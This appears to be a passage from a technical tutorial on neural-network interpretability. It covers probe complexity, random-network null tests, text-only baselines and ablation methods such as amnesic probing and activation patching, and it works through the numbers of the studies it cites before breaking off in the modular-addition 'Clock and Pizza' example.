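Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that accounts for both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. According to Belinkov, they estimate the minimum description length, which is the length of the shortest code that would transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

One way to compute such a length is to send the labels in batches and train the probe on those already sent. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. Suppose there are 1,000 images of 7s, half of them crossed. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each because there is no trained probe yet. If a probe trained on those 100 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for every remaining image, the other 900 labels take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If a probe on another network's activations needed 500 labels to do equally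 well, the total would be about 576 bits. By this measure, the bar is easier to read from the first network's activations, even though both probes end up equally accurate.

Voita and Titov's measure puts a number on how easily a probe can extract information, although the number still depends on the type of probe and the dataset. Belinkov reports that, by this measure, probes trained on real tasks differed in complexity from those trained on control tasks. A simpler way to test ease of extraction is to reduce the probe's training data. Hewitt and Liang cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that probes identified parts of speech almost equally well from trained and untrained networks, but did significantly better with the trained networks when the probes had less training data.

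### Comparison with untrained networks

A network with random weights can support an accurate probe because random calculations often preserve information. Suppose each word has a random but fixed list of numbers e, and the activation for a film review of n words is their average. A linear probe on that activation computes, apart from a constant,

w·a = (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·eₙ) / n.

Each word contributes its own score w·e, so the probe can learn a high score for "wonderful" and a low one for "dull". It will predict many reviews correctly even though the lists of numbers mean nothing.

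*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a probe's score against such networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

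The test starts with the probe's score on the trained network, T_obs. The researcher then creates B random networks with the same architecture, trains a probe on each, and records the scores T₁ to T_B. The p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 to both parts counts the trained network as a member of the group. If training had made no difference, its score would be equally likely to have any rank, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

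Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three properties. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and averaged BERT's activations over each sentence. At every layer, linear probes did better than guessing at predicting whether a sentence was positive or negative. In the paper's first version, which used 20 randomly reinitialised networks for comparison, the probes' performance on BERT did not differ significantly from their performance on those networks at any layer, though the gap widened in the later layers.

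For parts of speech, they probed the activations of individual words in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random networks, and by a much smaller margin than over the usual baseline of always choosing the most common tag. Accuracy was also highest in these layers, as in earlier studies. Comparing BERT with random networks therefore ruled out many apparent discoveries, but not all of them.

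The third experiment examined an earlier claim that language models represent the locations of places. The probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations of place names in Pythia-160M, a small research model. This time the random networks kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. In the revised version, which used 100 such networks, the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. (The first version gave 0.12 for the embeddings, which contradicted its statement that random layers reduced the score to 0.38.) The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. Méloux and colleagues still call the improvement slight, so scores must have varied very little between the random networks.

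### How many random networks are enough?

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one of them does as well as the trained BERT at a given layer, p rises to 2/21, about 0.095, and the difference at that layer is no longer significant. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that trained and random networks were equally good.

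Testing several layers requires more networks. If a researcher tested 12 independent layers at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The scores of neighbouring layers are related, so the real figure is usually lower, but some correction is still necessary. The simplest is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest possible p-value with B networks is 1/(B + 1), so meeting this threshold takes at least 239 networks. With the 100 networks in the revised version, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is too high.

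A single test across all layers needs fewer random networks. The researcher compares the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network, and 19 random networks are enough to reach p = 0.05. However, a significant result shows only that training helped at some layer, not which one.

### Choosing a fair null model

A null model is a comparison case that lacks the learned structure being claimed, so the right one depends on the claim. Experiments on parts of speech show how much the choice matters. When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2, a linear probe's accuracy fell to 38.84%. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained representations of single words and randomised only the layers that combine them. Their linear probe still scored 96.3%, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the trained layers. The two studies differ in other ways, but much of the gap between 38.84% and 96.3%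 probably comes from keeping the trained word representations.

Resetting the whole network shows how much training as a whole contributed. Resetting only the layers after the embeddings shows what those layers added, which is the fairer test of a claim that a network builds a map of the world as it processes a place name. But random layers make the map harder to read, so beating them isn't quite enough to support that claim, and a researcher should also compare the trained layers with the embeddings. In the Pythia experiment, a layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random layers' 0.38 but still be worse than the embeddings' 0.45.

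Méloux and colleagues also list random rotations of the latent space as a possible null model. This can't work for a linear probe. If a rotation Q turns each activation a into Qa, rotating the probe's weights w to Qw gives the same output, because (Qw)·(Qa) = w·a. Every rotated copy therefore supports the same accuracy, and the p-value is always 1. Rotation is a sensible comparison for claims about single coordinates, such as that one represents slant, because it mixes the coordinates.

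Random noise is too easy a comparison for many purposes. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) converted the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, into eight possible symbols and used Gaussian noise as a baseline. The frequencies of the symbols differed significantly between kinds of action. The symbols carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the action, out of a possible 3 by Liu's measure. Liu argues that any structure in the symbols must come from what V-JEPA 2 learned, because its weights were frozen. Freezing the weights does ensure that the symbols reflect the network's activations, but an untrained network would also pass on some of the pixel differences between videos of different actions. Noise has no connection to the videos, so beating it can't show that training produced the structure.

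Méloux and colleagues call correcting these artefacts "a very low bar", even with a well-chosen null model. Passing the test rules out the explanation that random computation would have done as well, but many others remain. A sentiment probe that beats every random network might be detecting the film's genre rather than the writer's attitude, if training made genre easier to extract and reviewers liked some genres more. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test findings against specific alternatives like this and to report how uncertain the results are. Random networks have also yielded plausible results with other methods, including sparse autoencoders (covered in a later section).

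### Properties the task did not need

Even if training made a property easier to read, the network may not have needed it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. According to Belinkov's review, they built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help a network tell the examples apart. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the network's activations.

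The equivalent for digits would be to train the classifier without any crossed 7s, then probe it on 7s with and without the bar. The bar changes the pixels, which changes the activations, and training would not have taught the network to remove the difference. A probe could therefore detect the bar even though the network never had a reason to.

Other evidence suggests that decodability and use are connected. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that the easier a property was to extract, as measured by description length, the more consistent the model's predictions were with relying on it. An easily extracted property is therefore a better candidate for one the network uses. But this relationship is a correlation, and the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues shows why a probe alone can't establish that the network uses a property.

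### Surface differences between datasets

A probe learns to tell two sets of inputs apart, and it can use any difference between them to do so. If all the crossed 7s came from one scanner and all the uncrossed ones from another, a probe could succeed by detecting the scanner. Testing it on held-out images from the same two scanners would not reveal the mistake, and neither would comparing it with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

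For language models, researchers now often train a second classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that recognise unsafe prompts. One text classifier uses the prompt's word counts, with more weight on rare words, and is the same kind of classifier as the probe. Others use pairs of neighbouring words, short sequences of characters, or just the prompt's length. The best, which uses character sequences, is the baseline the probe has to beat.

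Such baselines can be surprisingly good. The probes in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted prompts into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks questions by how demanding they are. The probes reached 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 16.7%. A classifier based on word counts reached 73%, so wording alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. The paper concludes that surface wording doesn't fully explain the probes' score. The remaining 17 points need an explanation, but a better text classifier might narrow the gap.

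Surface similarity also affects how well a probe transfers. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examined probing accuracy across 40 sets of sentences, each about a different grammatical rule. Accuracy correlated with how similar the sets were in sentence length and vocabulary, but these similarities did not determine whether probing succeeded. A probe that works on new sentences is better evidence for a general property if they do not resemble those it was trained on.

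Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison into a scale with two reference points. The floor is the R² that simple features of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the highest R² possible from the full input. The share of the available range that the probe covers is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested the idea on small networks that combine the results of simulated studies. Each study has a stated margin of error, but the studies also vary for a hidden reason, and the network has to infer how much. The probe's target depended on both the stated errors and the hidden variation. When Garg changed the data so that the stated errors dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U therefore went from 0.63/0.81, or 78%, to 0.31/0.38, or 82%. The new data contained less information,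 but the network retained about the same share of it, so the lower R² doesn't show that it had stopped encoding the hidden variation.

Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly in simulations, but for real models they are estimates, and underestimating the ceiling makes U too high. Garg also rechecked four influential studies that had concluded language models represent where places are, the board position in Othello, whether a statement is true, and users' demographic traits. Some of these conclusions held up when the floor came from the input text, but for others the text could explain most of the probe's success.

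Subtracting a baseline can introduce new errors. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to use probes to detect contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data. The probe separates suspect questions from reference questions thought to be absent from that data. Because the two sets may also differ in topic or style, the obvious correction is to subtract the accuracy of a classifier that uses only surface features from the probe's accuracy.

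In simulations without contamination, the test wrongly detected it 3% of the time when Braun included 96 surface features, matching the number of coordinates in the activations, and 99% of the time with 1,200 features. A classifier with more features needs more data to find the useful ones, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. The probe's lead over the baseline therefore grew, even though the activations contained nothing new.

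Braun then switched to comparing how accuracy changes from layer to layer, and estimated the effect of surface differences by splitting the reference questions into two dissimilar halves. This worked in simulations, but on real models the estimated correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label scores used for the test. If the two sources of variation are independent, the true spread is √(1 + 1.30²) to √(1 + 1.56²) times the spread used in the test, or about 1.6 to 1.9 times. A comparison with an estimated baseline should include the baseline's uncertainty, and doing so here changed the only significant result from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745. The method found no contamination even in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

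### What a positive or negative result permits

A failed probe shows only that this type of probe, with this much data, could not read the property from this layer. Suppose a latent space has one coordinate for slant and one for stroke thickness, each equal to −1 or 1. A linear probe for whether the two have the same sign must separate (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line does this, so the probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A linear probe that also receives the product of the two coordinates can classify all four correctly.

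Small test sets are another reason for caution. With 100 test images, half of them crossed, a probe that guesses scores 50% on average with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a score of 55% could easily be luck. A negative result is more convincing if the researcher has shown that the same procedure detects effects of a known size. Braun did this in simulations. When accuracy rose by one to two percentage points between the first layer and the best one, the final procedure detected the rise about 80% of the time.

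Probes read sentiment from BERT's activations better than guessing at every layer, but they did not beat probes on untrained networks. This casts doubt on the claim that BERT's training put the information there or made it easier to read, but not on the claim that the information can be decoded.

A probe that succeeds on held-out data shows that the property can be decoded from that layer, for inputs like those in the test set. The probe has to beat a good text classifier to show that the activations offer more than the wording of the prompt, and it has to beat probes on untrained networks to show that training contributed to the result. High accuracy from a simple probe, or a short description length, is better evidence that the information is easy to extract than high accuracy from a large probe.

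Even perfect probe accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the property, as the earlier example of stroke thickness illustrated. Higher accuracy on a trained network than on an untrained one doesn't show it either, because training can make an unused direction clearer as a side effect. But the probe's weights identify a specific direction to test. A researcher can remove that direction from the activations and see whether the network's answers change.

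## Ablations: testing whether the model uses the structure

A probe can rely heavily on a direction that the network barely uses. Suppose crossed and uncrossed 7s lie 6 units apart along a unit vector v in the digit classifier's latent space. As in the earlier example, a probe can then tell them apart almost perfectly. The bar's effect on the classifier's answer depends on W, whose rows w₇ and w₁ produce the scores for 7 and 1. The bar changes the gap between these scores by 6(w₇ − w₁)·v. When (w₇ − w₁)·v is 0.5, the gap changes by 3, which multiplies the odds of 7 against 1 by e³, or about 20. When it is 0.01, the odds change by only 6%, although the probe is just as accurate.

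For the digit classifier, one can calculate this effect directly from W, because a single step separates the activation from the scores. Large models have many layers after the activation, so researchers edit the activation, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs.

### Ways of editing an activation

The simplest edits replace a layer's whole output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its output for a different input chosen at random.

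Removing one direction leaves more of the activation intact. For an activation h and a unit vector v, the edit is

h′ = h − (v·h)v,

where v·h is the coordinate of h along v. Take h = (3, 4, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The coordinate is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and subtracting 5v = (3, 4, 0) leaves (0, 0, 1). Instead of setting the coordinate to zero, a researcher can set it to any value p with h′ = h + (p − v·h)v. The table shows three choices, and in the last one the other input has the activation (5, 0, 7).

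| Edit | New coordinate along v | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Use the dataset mean | 2 | (1.2, 1.6, 1) |
| Use the value from another input | 3 | (1.8, 2.4, 1) |

The choice of replacement value matters when zero is unusual. If every image has a coordinate close to 2, setting it to zero shifts every activation by about 2, which may disrupt later layers even if they are insensitive to the small differences between images. Using the mean avoids that shift. But if crossed 7s sit at 3 and uncrossed 7s at −3, their mean is 0, a value that hardly any real 7 has. Resampling uses only values that occur, but it adds noise because the result depends on which input supplies the replacement.

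The method is called activation patching when the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, stores the output of one component, and then runs the Colosseum prompt with the stored output in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. This result is more specific than a loss of accuracy, which almost any damage could cause.

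### Telling use from damage

One control is to make an edit of the same size in a random direction. Removing the same number of random directions isn't enough, because the edits can differ in size. For example, an activation with 64 numbers and length 8 typically has a coordinate of about 1 along a random direction. If its coordinate along v is 5, removing v moves it about five times as far as removing a random direction would, so a fair comparison moves it 5 units in a random direction.

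Another control is to test the network on a task the ablation shouldn't affect. For example, removing the direction for crossed 7s should leave the network's accuracy on 3s and 8s roughly unchanged.

The researcher should also predict how the output will change. If the network uses the bar to tell 7s from 1s, removing it should make the network classify some crossed 7s as 1s, not as 0s or 8s. The next section describes such a prediction for networks that learned modular addition.

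### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties when it predicts words. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final activations.
2. Remove from every activation all the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label.
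4. Pass the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step and measure its accuracy.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeatedly removes directions that encode a property from a model's activations. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. They also added the property's true labels back to the edited activations and retrained the prediction step. Accuracy should then recover if losing the property caused the drop.

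The table shows their results in percent. Word accuracy was high before any removal, at about 94%, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
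| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but apparently not used. Probes found them with about 84% accuracy, yet removing the information about them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers.

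Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with importance. Elazar and colleagues conclude that good probing performance doesn't imply that the model uses the property, and the result for phrase boundaries supports this. The correlation is weaker evidence, because with six properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant by the usual threshold. Raw accuracies are also hard to compare, as always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for names and 11% of the time for dependencies. After subtracting that baseline from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss of word accuracy is 0.77.

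The losses also rank in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, which ranges from 738 down to 22. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that removing different numbers of directions makes it hard to say which property matters most.

Their most specific evidence comes from a version in which BERT had to predict hidden words. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, while random removal left it at 84%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal. These are the kinds of mistakes we would expect from a model without part-of-speech information.

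### Removing fewer directions

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for dependencies and both sets of part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, respectively. For dependencies and the 45-tag set, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the control failed.

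The random-direction control had little chance of working at that scale, because BERT's activations contain only 768 numbers. Removing 779 random directions erases them, and removing 765 leaves three dimensions. Some accuracy remained after INLP's directions were removed, so those directions evidently overlapped.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two methods that make smaller edits. Mean projection removes only one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all other labels. LEACE makes a single small edit that provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. The table gives word accuracy after each kind of removal, compared with 94.1% before.

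| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

Dependencies seemed to matter more than the 45 tags when INLP was used to remove them, but they matter less than the tags with the other methods. Most of their apparent importance therefore came from other information that INLP removed along with them.

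Removing as many random directions as the newer methods did left accuracy above 93%. This test is easier to pass than it looks, because 12 random directions contain on average only 1.6% of the squared length of a 768-number activation, and the differences between label averages probably contain more. Restoring the labels gave better evidence, bringing accuracy to about 97% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% for dependencies after INLP.

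### Edited activations that no input produces

Even a precise removal can create an activation that the network would never compute. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock" because "boy" is singular. Changing the activation from singular to plural corresponds to a real sentence about boys, but removing the distinction corresponds to no sentence, because every English subject is either singular or plural.

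They measured how well different edits worked with separate probes, trained on other data. Completeness is how closely the probe's answer for the target property matches the intended one. For a swap, this means full confidence in the new value, and for a removal it means complete indecision. Preservation is how little the probe's answer for another property changes, here the number of the other noun, "keys". (Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe.) Reliability combines the two:

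reliability = 2 × completeness × preservation / (completeness + preservation).

An edit that does nothing preserves everything but has zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. The table shows the best setting for each of four methods at BERT's last layer.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
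| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers to find their directions, so the difference comes from how they used those directions. Canby and colleagues suspect that the separate probes were unreliable after a removal because they were not trained on such activations. If so, the low scores are partly due to how they were measured. But BERT's later layers were not trained on such activations either, so a change in BERT's predictions after a removal is harder to interpret than a change after a swap.

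No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear swaps did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, which suggests that a method validated on the last layer may fail on earlier ones.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three measures to newer models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its new method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and, in all but one set of sentences, higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and a related nonlinear method. This is clear progress on swapping a chosen property, but the preservation score still covers only the properties that researchers thought to probe, so an edit could disturb others without lowering the score.

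### Directions that steer the output

Researchers can also push activations along a direction and check whether the model's text changes as expected. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of finding such directions on four language models. They tried to make the models mention ten topics, such as coffee or yoga, while continuing 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an edit as successful if the topic's name appeared in the text.

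The probes recognised every topic with 100% accuracy on test data, but edits along their directions had to be much larger than edits made with the logit lens or the tuned lens. Both lenses work backwards from the table the model uses to turn activations into word scores. They succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the probes' weaker results to accidental correlations in their training examples. The comparison somewhat favoured the lenses, because success meant producing a particular word and a lens direction is defined by that word's score.

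Asking the model to mention the topic worked better than any edit, which is a reason to use prompts if the goal is control. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model uses a direction, because a prompt can't test that.

They also found that edits made with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions without labels, were nearly at right angles to those made with the two lenses, even when all three methods succeeded. Very different edits can therefore produce the same behaviour, so the success of one doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

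### Layers that compensate

An ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other parts of the network make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on 1,209 factual prompts in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They measured each layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced that output with the layer's outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

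For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the score of the model's preferred word by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect the fall to be at least that large, since later layers also lose an input they may need. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that adds 2 to the score would appear to add only 0.6.

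Some researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, which trains a network to work with parts missing. This model was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect in five of seven language model families. Each layer adds a vector to the running total, and the next layer tends to add one that points partly the opposite way, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added a vector in the same direction as the missing one. They caution that full removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so this apparent replacement may have a different cause from the usual correction.

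The analysis by Patrawala and colleagues also shows which changes survive the next layer. If a small change Δ makes the next layer add λΔ, the change in the running total becomes (1 + λ)Δ. Among the strongest directions in a layer's contribution, many had λ near −1, so the next layer almost entirely erased the change. Others had λ near 0.5, so the change grew by about half. Removing a direction with λ near −1 may have little effect on the output, even if the next layer uses the information before erasing it. They propose intervening on directions that the next layer doesn't correct, but have not yet tested this.

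Researchers usually control for compensation by holding all later layers at their original outputs during the ablation, which isolates the direct effect. They can also ablate the suspected backups together with the original layer. An ordinary ablation is still useful for testing whether the network can function without the layer, but it doesn't measure how much the layer contributes when the network is intact.

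### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a patch changes the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, with values (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. Later layers ignore the first coordinate. The second could change the output, but it is the same for both inputs.

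Patching either coordinate from A into B leaves the output unchanged, but patching along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 changes it. The coordinates along v are 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so the patch adds 1.41v = (1, 1) to B's activation and produces (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has for neither input. A researcher who searched for the direction with the largest effect could find v and conclude that the network stores the difference between A and B there.

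The conditions for this illusion are common. The digit classifier has at least 54 independent directions that W ignores, and the feed-forward parts of language models also have many ignored directions, because they compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one. Makelov and colleagues report examples in GPT-2, both in recalling facts and in a task where the model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John handed over some milk, and has to name Mary as the recipient. They also found a direction for the second task that held up under further checks, and they argue that patches to the running total are less prone to the illusion.

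To detect the illusion, they split v into a part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and a part that affects its output, then patch only the effective part. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect a dormant pathway. In the example, the effective part is the second coordinate, and patching it alone does nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects sound directions. They use a toy network from the original paper, with activations (x, 0, x) and an output equal to twice the second number plus the third. The third number clearly carries the signal. Patching its value from x = 5 into the x = 1 activations gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching that part alone gives an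 output of only 1.8.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the effective part at its reduced length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a unit vector. If we rescale the effective part to length 1, the patch produces (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, the same as before. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the vector and say that this makes the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes the discrepancy. The sound direction in their toy network therefore passes the check, while the illusory one above fails it.

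Wu and colleagues' objection to the experimental evidence is stronger. In the sentence task, patches in the feed-forward layers switched GPT-2 to the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves the task with 91.6% accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on the change in the gap between the two names' scores. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and note that they routinely see much higher rates, around 85% in one study of another model.

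They also reject the word "illusion", because real activations often vary along ignored directions and a method should be able to discover this. Makelov and colleagues accept that a network could contain pathways that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would represent the property this way. Both sides agree on the algebra. In practice, a successful patch along a direction found by optimisation needs a second check, such as patching the direction's two parts separately, before it counts as evidence that the model uses the structure.

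### Matching an algorithm to a random network

Some researchers go beyond single directions and test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. They write down the algorithm's intermediate variables, learn a map between these variables and the network's activations, and patch one variable at a time. The score is the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Wu and colleagues regard an algorithm with a score of 100% as a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the patches tested.

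This depends on how flexible the map is. Méloux and colleagues report that Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

A simple construction shows how a flexible map can do this. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, whether the digit has a bar, and answers 7 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The map splits each activation into this variable and a remainder that identifies the individual image. A patch that changes the variable but keeps the remainder produces a combination that no real image has. The map can therefore assign that combination to any unused activation for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Every such patch succeeds as long as the network can produce both answers. The map encodes which answer to give, so the network's own weights could be random.

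A map of this kind is a lookup table, so testing it on new images would usually show that it doesn't generalize. Researchers can also allow only simple maps, such as rotations of the latent space, or fit the same kind of map to untrained networks and compare the scores, as in the random-network test for probes. But if a network stores a variable nonlinearly, as the results of Canby and colleagues suggest for BERT's earlier layers, a rotation may miss it.

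### When the output does not change

If ablating a direction changes the output in the predicted way and the result passes the controls, that supports the claim that the network uses something along that direction, at that layer and for inputs like those tested. Showing that the direction's label is accurate takes separate evidence. A direction labelled "crossed 7" might respond to any horizontal stroke at mid-height, in which case removing it would also affect some 4s.

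If the output doesn't change, the conclusion is less clear. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step model. The first step outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and the second adds f, so the final output is y = x + f. In a network that erases x, f is always −x, so y is zero with or without the ablation. In a network that repairs itself, f is normally zero but becomes u when x is set to zero, so y is u in both cases. Ablating x therefore changes neither network's output, even though x normally supplies all of the output in the self-repairing network and none in the erasing one.

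The removal may also have been incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers may have rebuilt the property from what remained. The test images can also hide an effect. If a network needs the bar only for untidy 7s, a test set of tidy ones would show no change.

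A null result is more convincing if a newly trained, more flexible probe also fails after the edit, and if ablating possible backups still changes nothing. The researcher should also show that the procedure can detect a direction known to matter. In the digit classifier, removing w₄ − w₉ has to destroy the distinction between 4s and 9s. If the researcher's code doesn't reproduce that result, its failure to find an effect for crossed 7s isn't evidence that the classifier ignores that feature.

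## Circles in latent space: pictures checked against the computation

An ablation is most informative when the researcher can predict its effect exactly, which is possible with arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after the sum is divided by 59. For 40 and 30, the answer is 11. Each network turns a number t into a learned vector, its embedding Eₜ, then combines the embeddings of the two inputs a and b and scores each of the 59 possible answers c.

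Two of these networks, Model A and Model B, are one-layer versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They differ only in their attention, the step that combines the embeddings. Model A always gives the two embeddings equal weight, while Model B learns weights that depend on the input. Both learned to answer every sum correctly.

PCA plots of the embeddings look alike for both networks. The 59 numbers lie evenly spaced around a circle, and other pairs of principal components show further circles with the numbers in a different order. On a circle of frequency k, the number t has the position

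Eₜ = (cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/59.

When k is 17, for example, each number sits 17 places around the circle from the one before it. Anyone comparing the plots would probably conclude that the two networks add in the same way.

### Two ways to add on a circle

An ordinary clock face has 12 numbers, 30° apart. On it, 8 is at 240°, 5 is at 150°, and 8 + 5 = 1.

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues (2023) had found in a network like Model B, adds the angles:

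1. Place a and b on the circle at the angles wa and wb.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at the angle w(a + b), using cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Score each answer c by how well its own point lines up with the result, which gives Q = cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 8 + 5, the angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The answer 1 scores 1.00 and its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87.

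In the Pizza algorithm, the calculation moves inside the circle:

1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle and keep its distance from the centre.
4. Score each answer as before, which now gives Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

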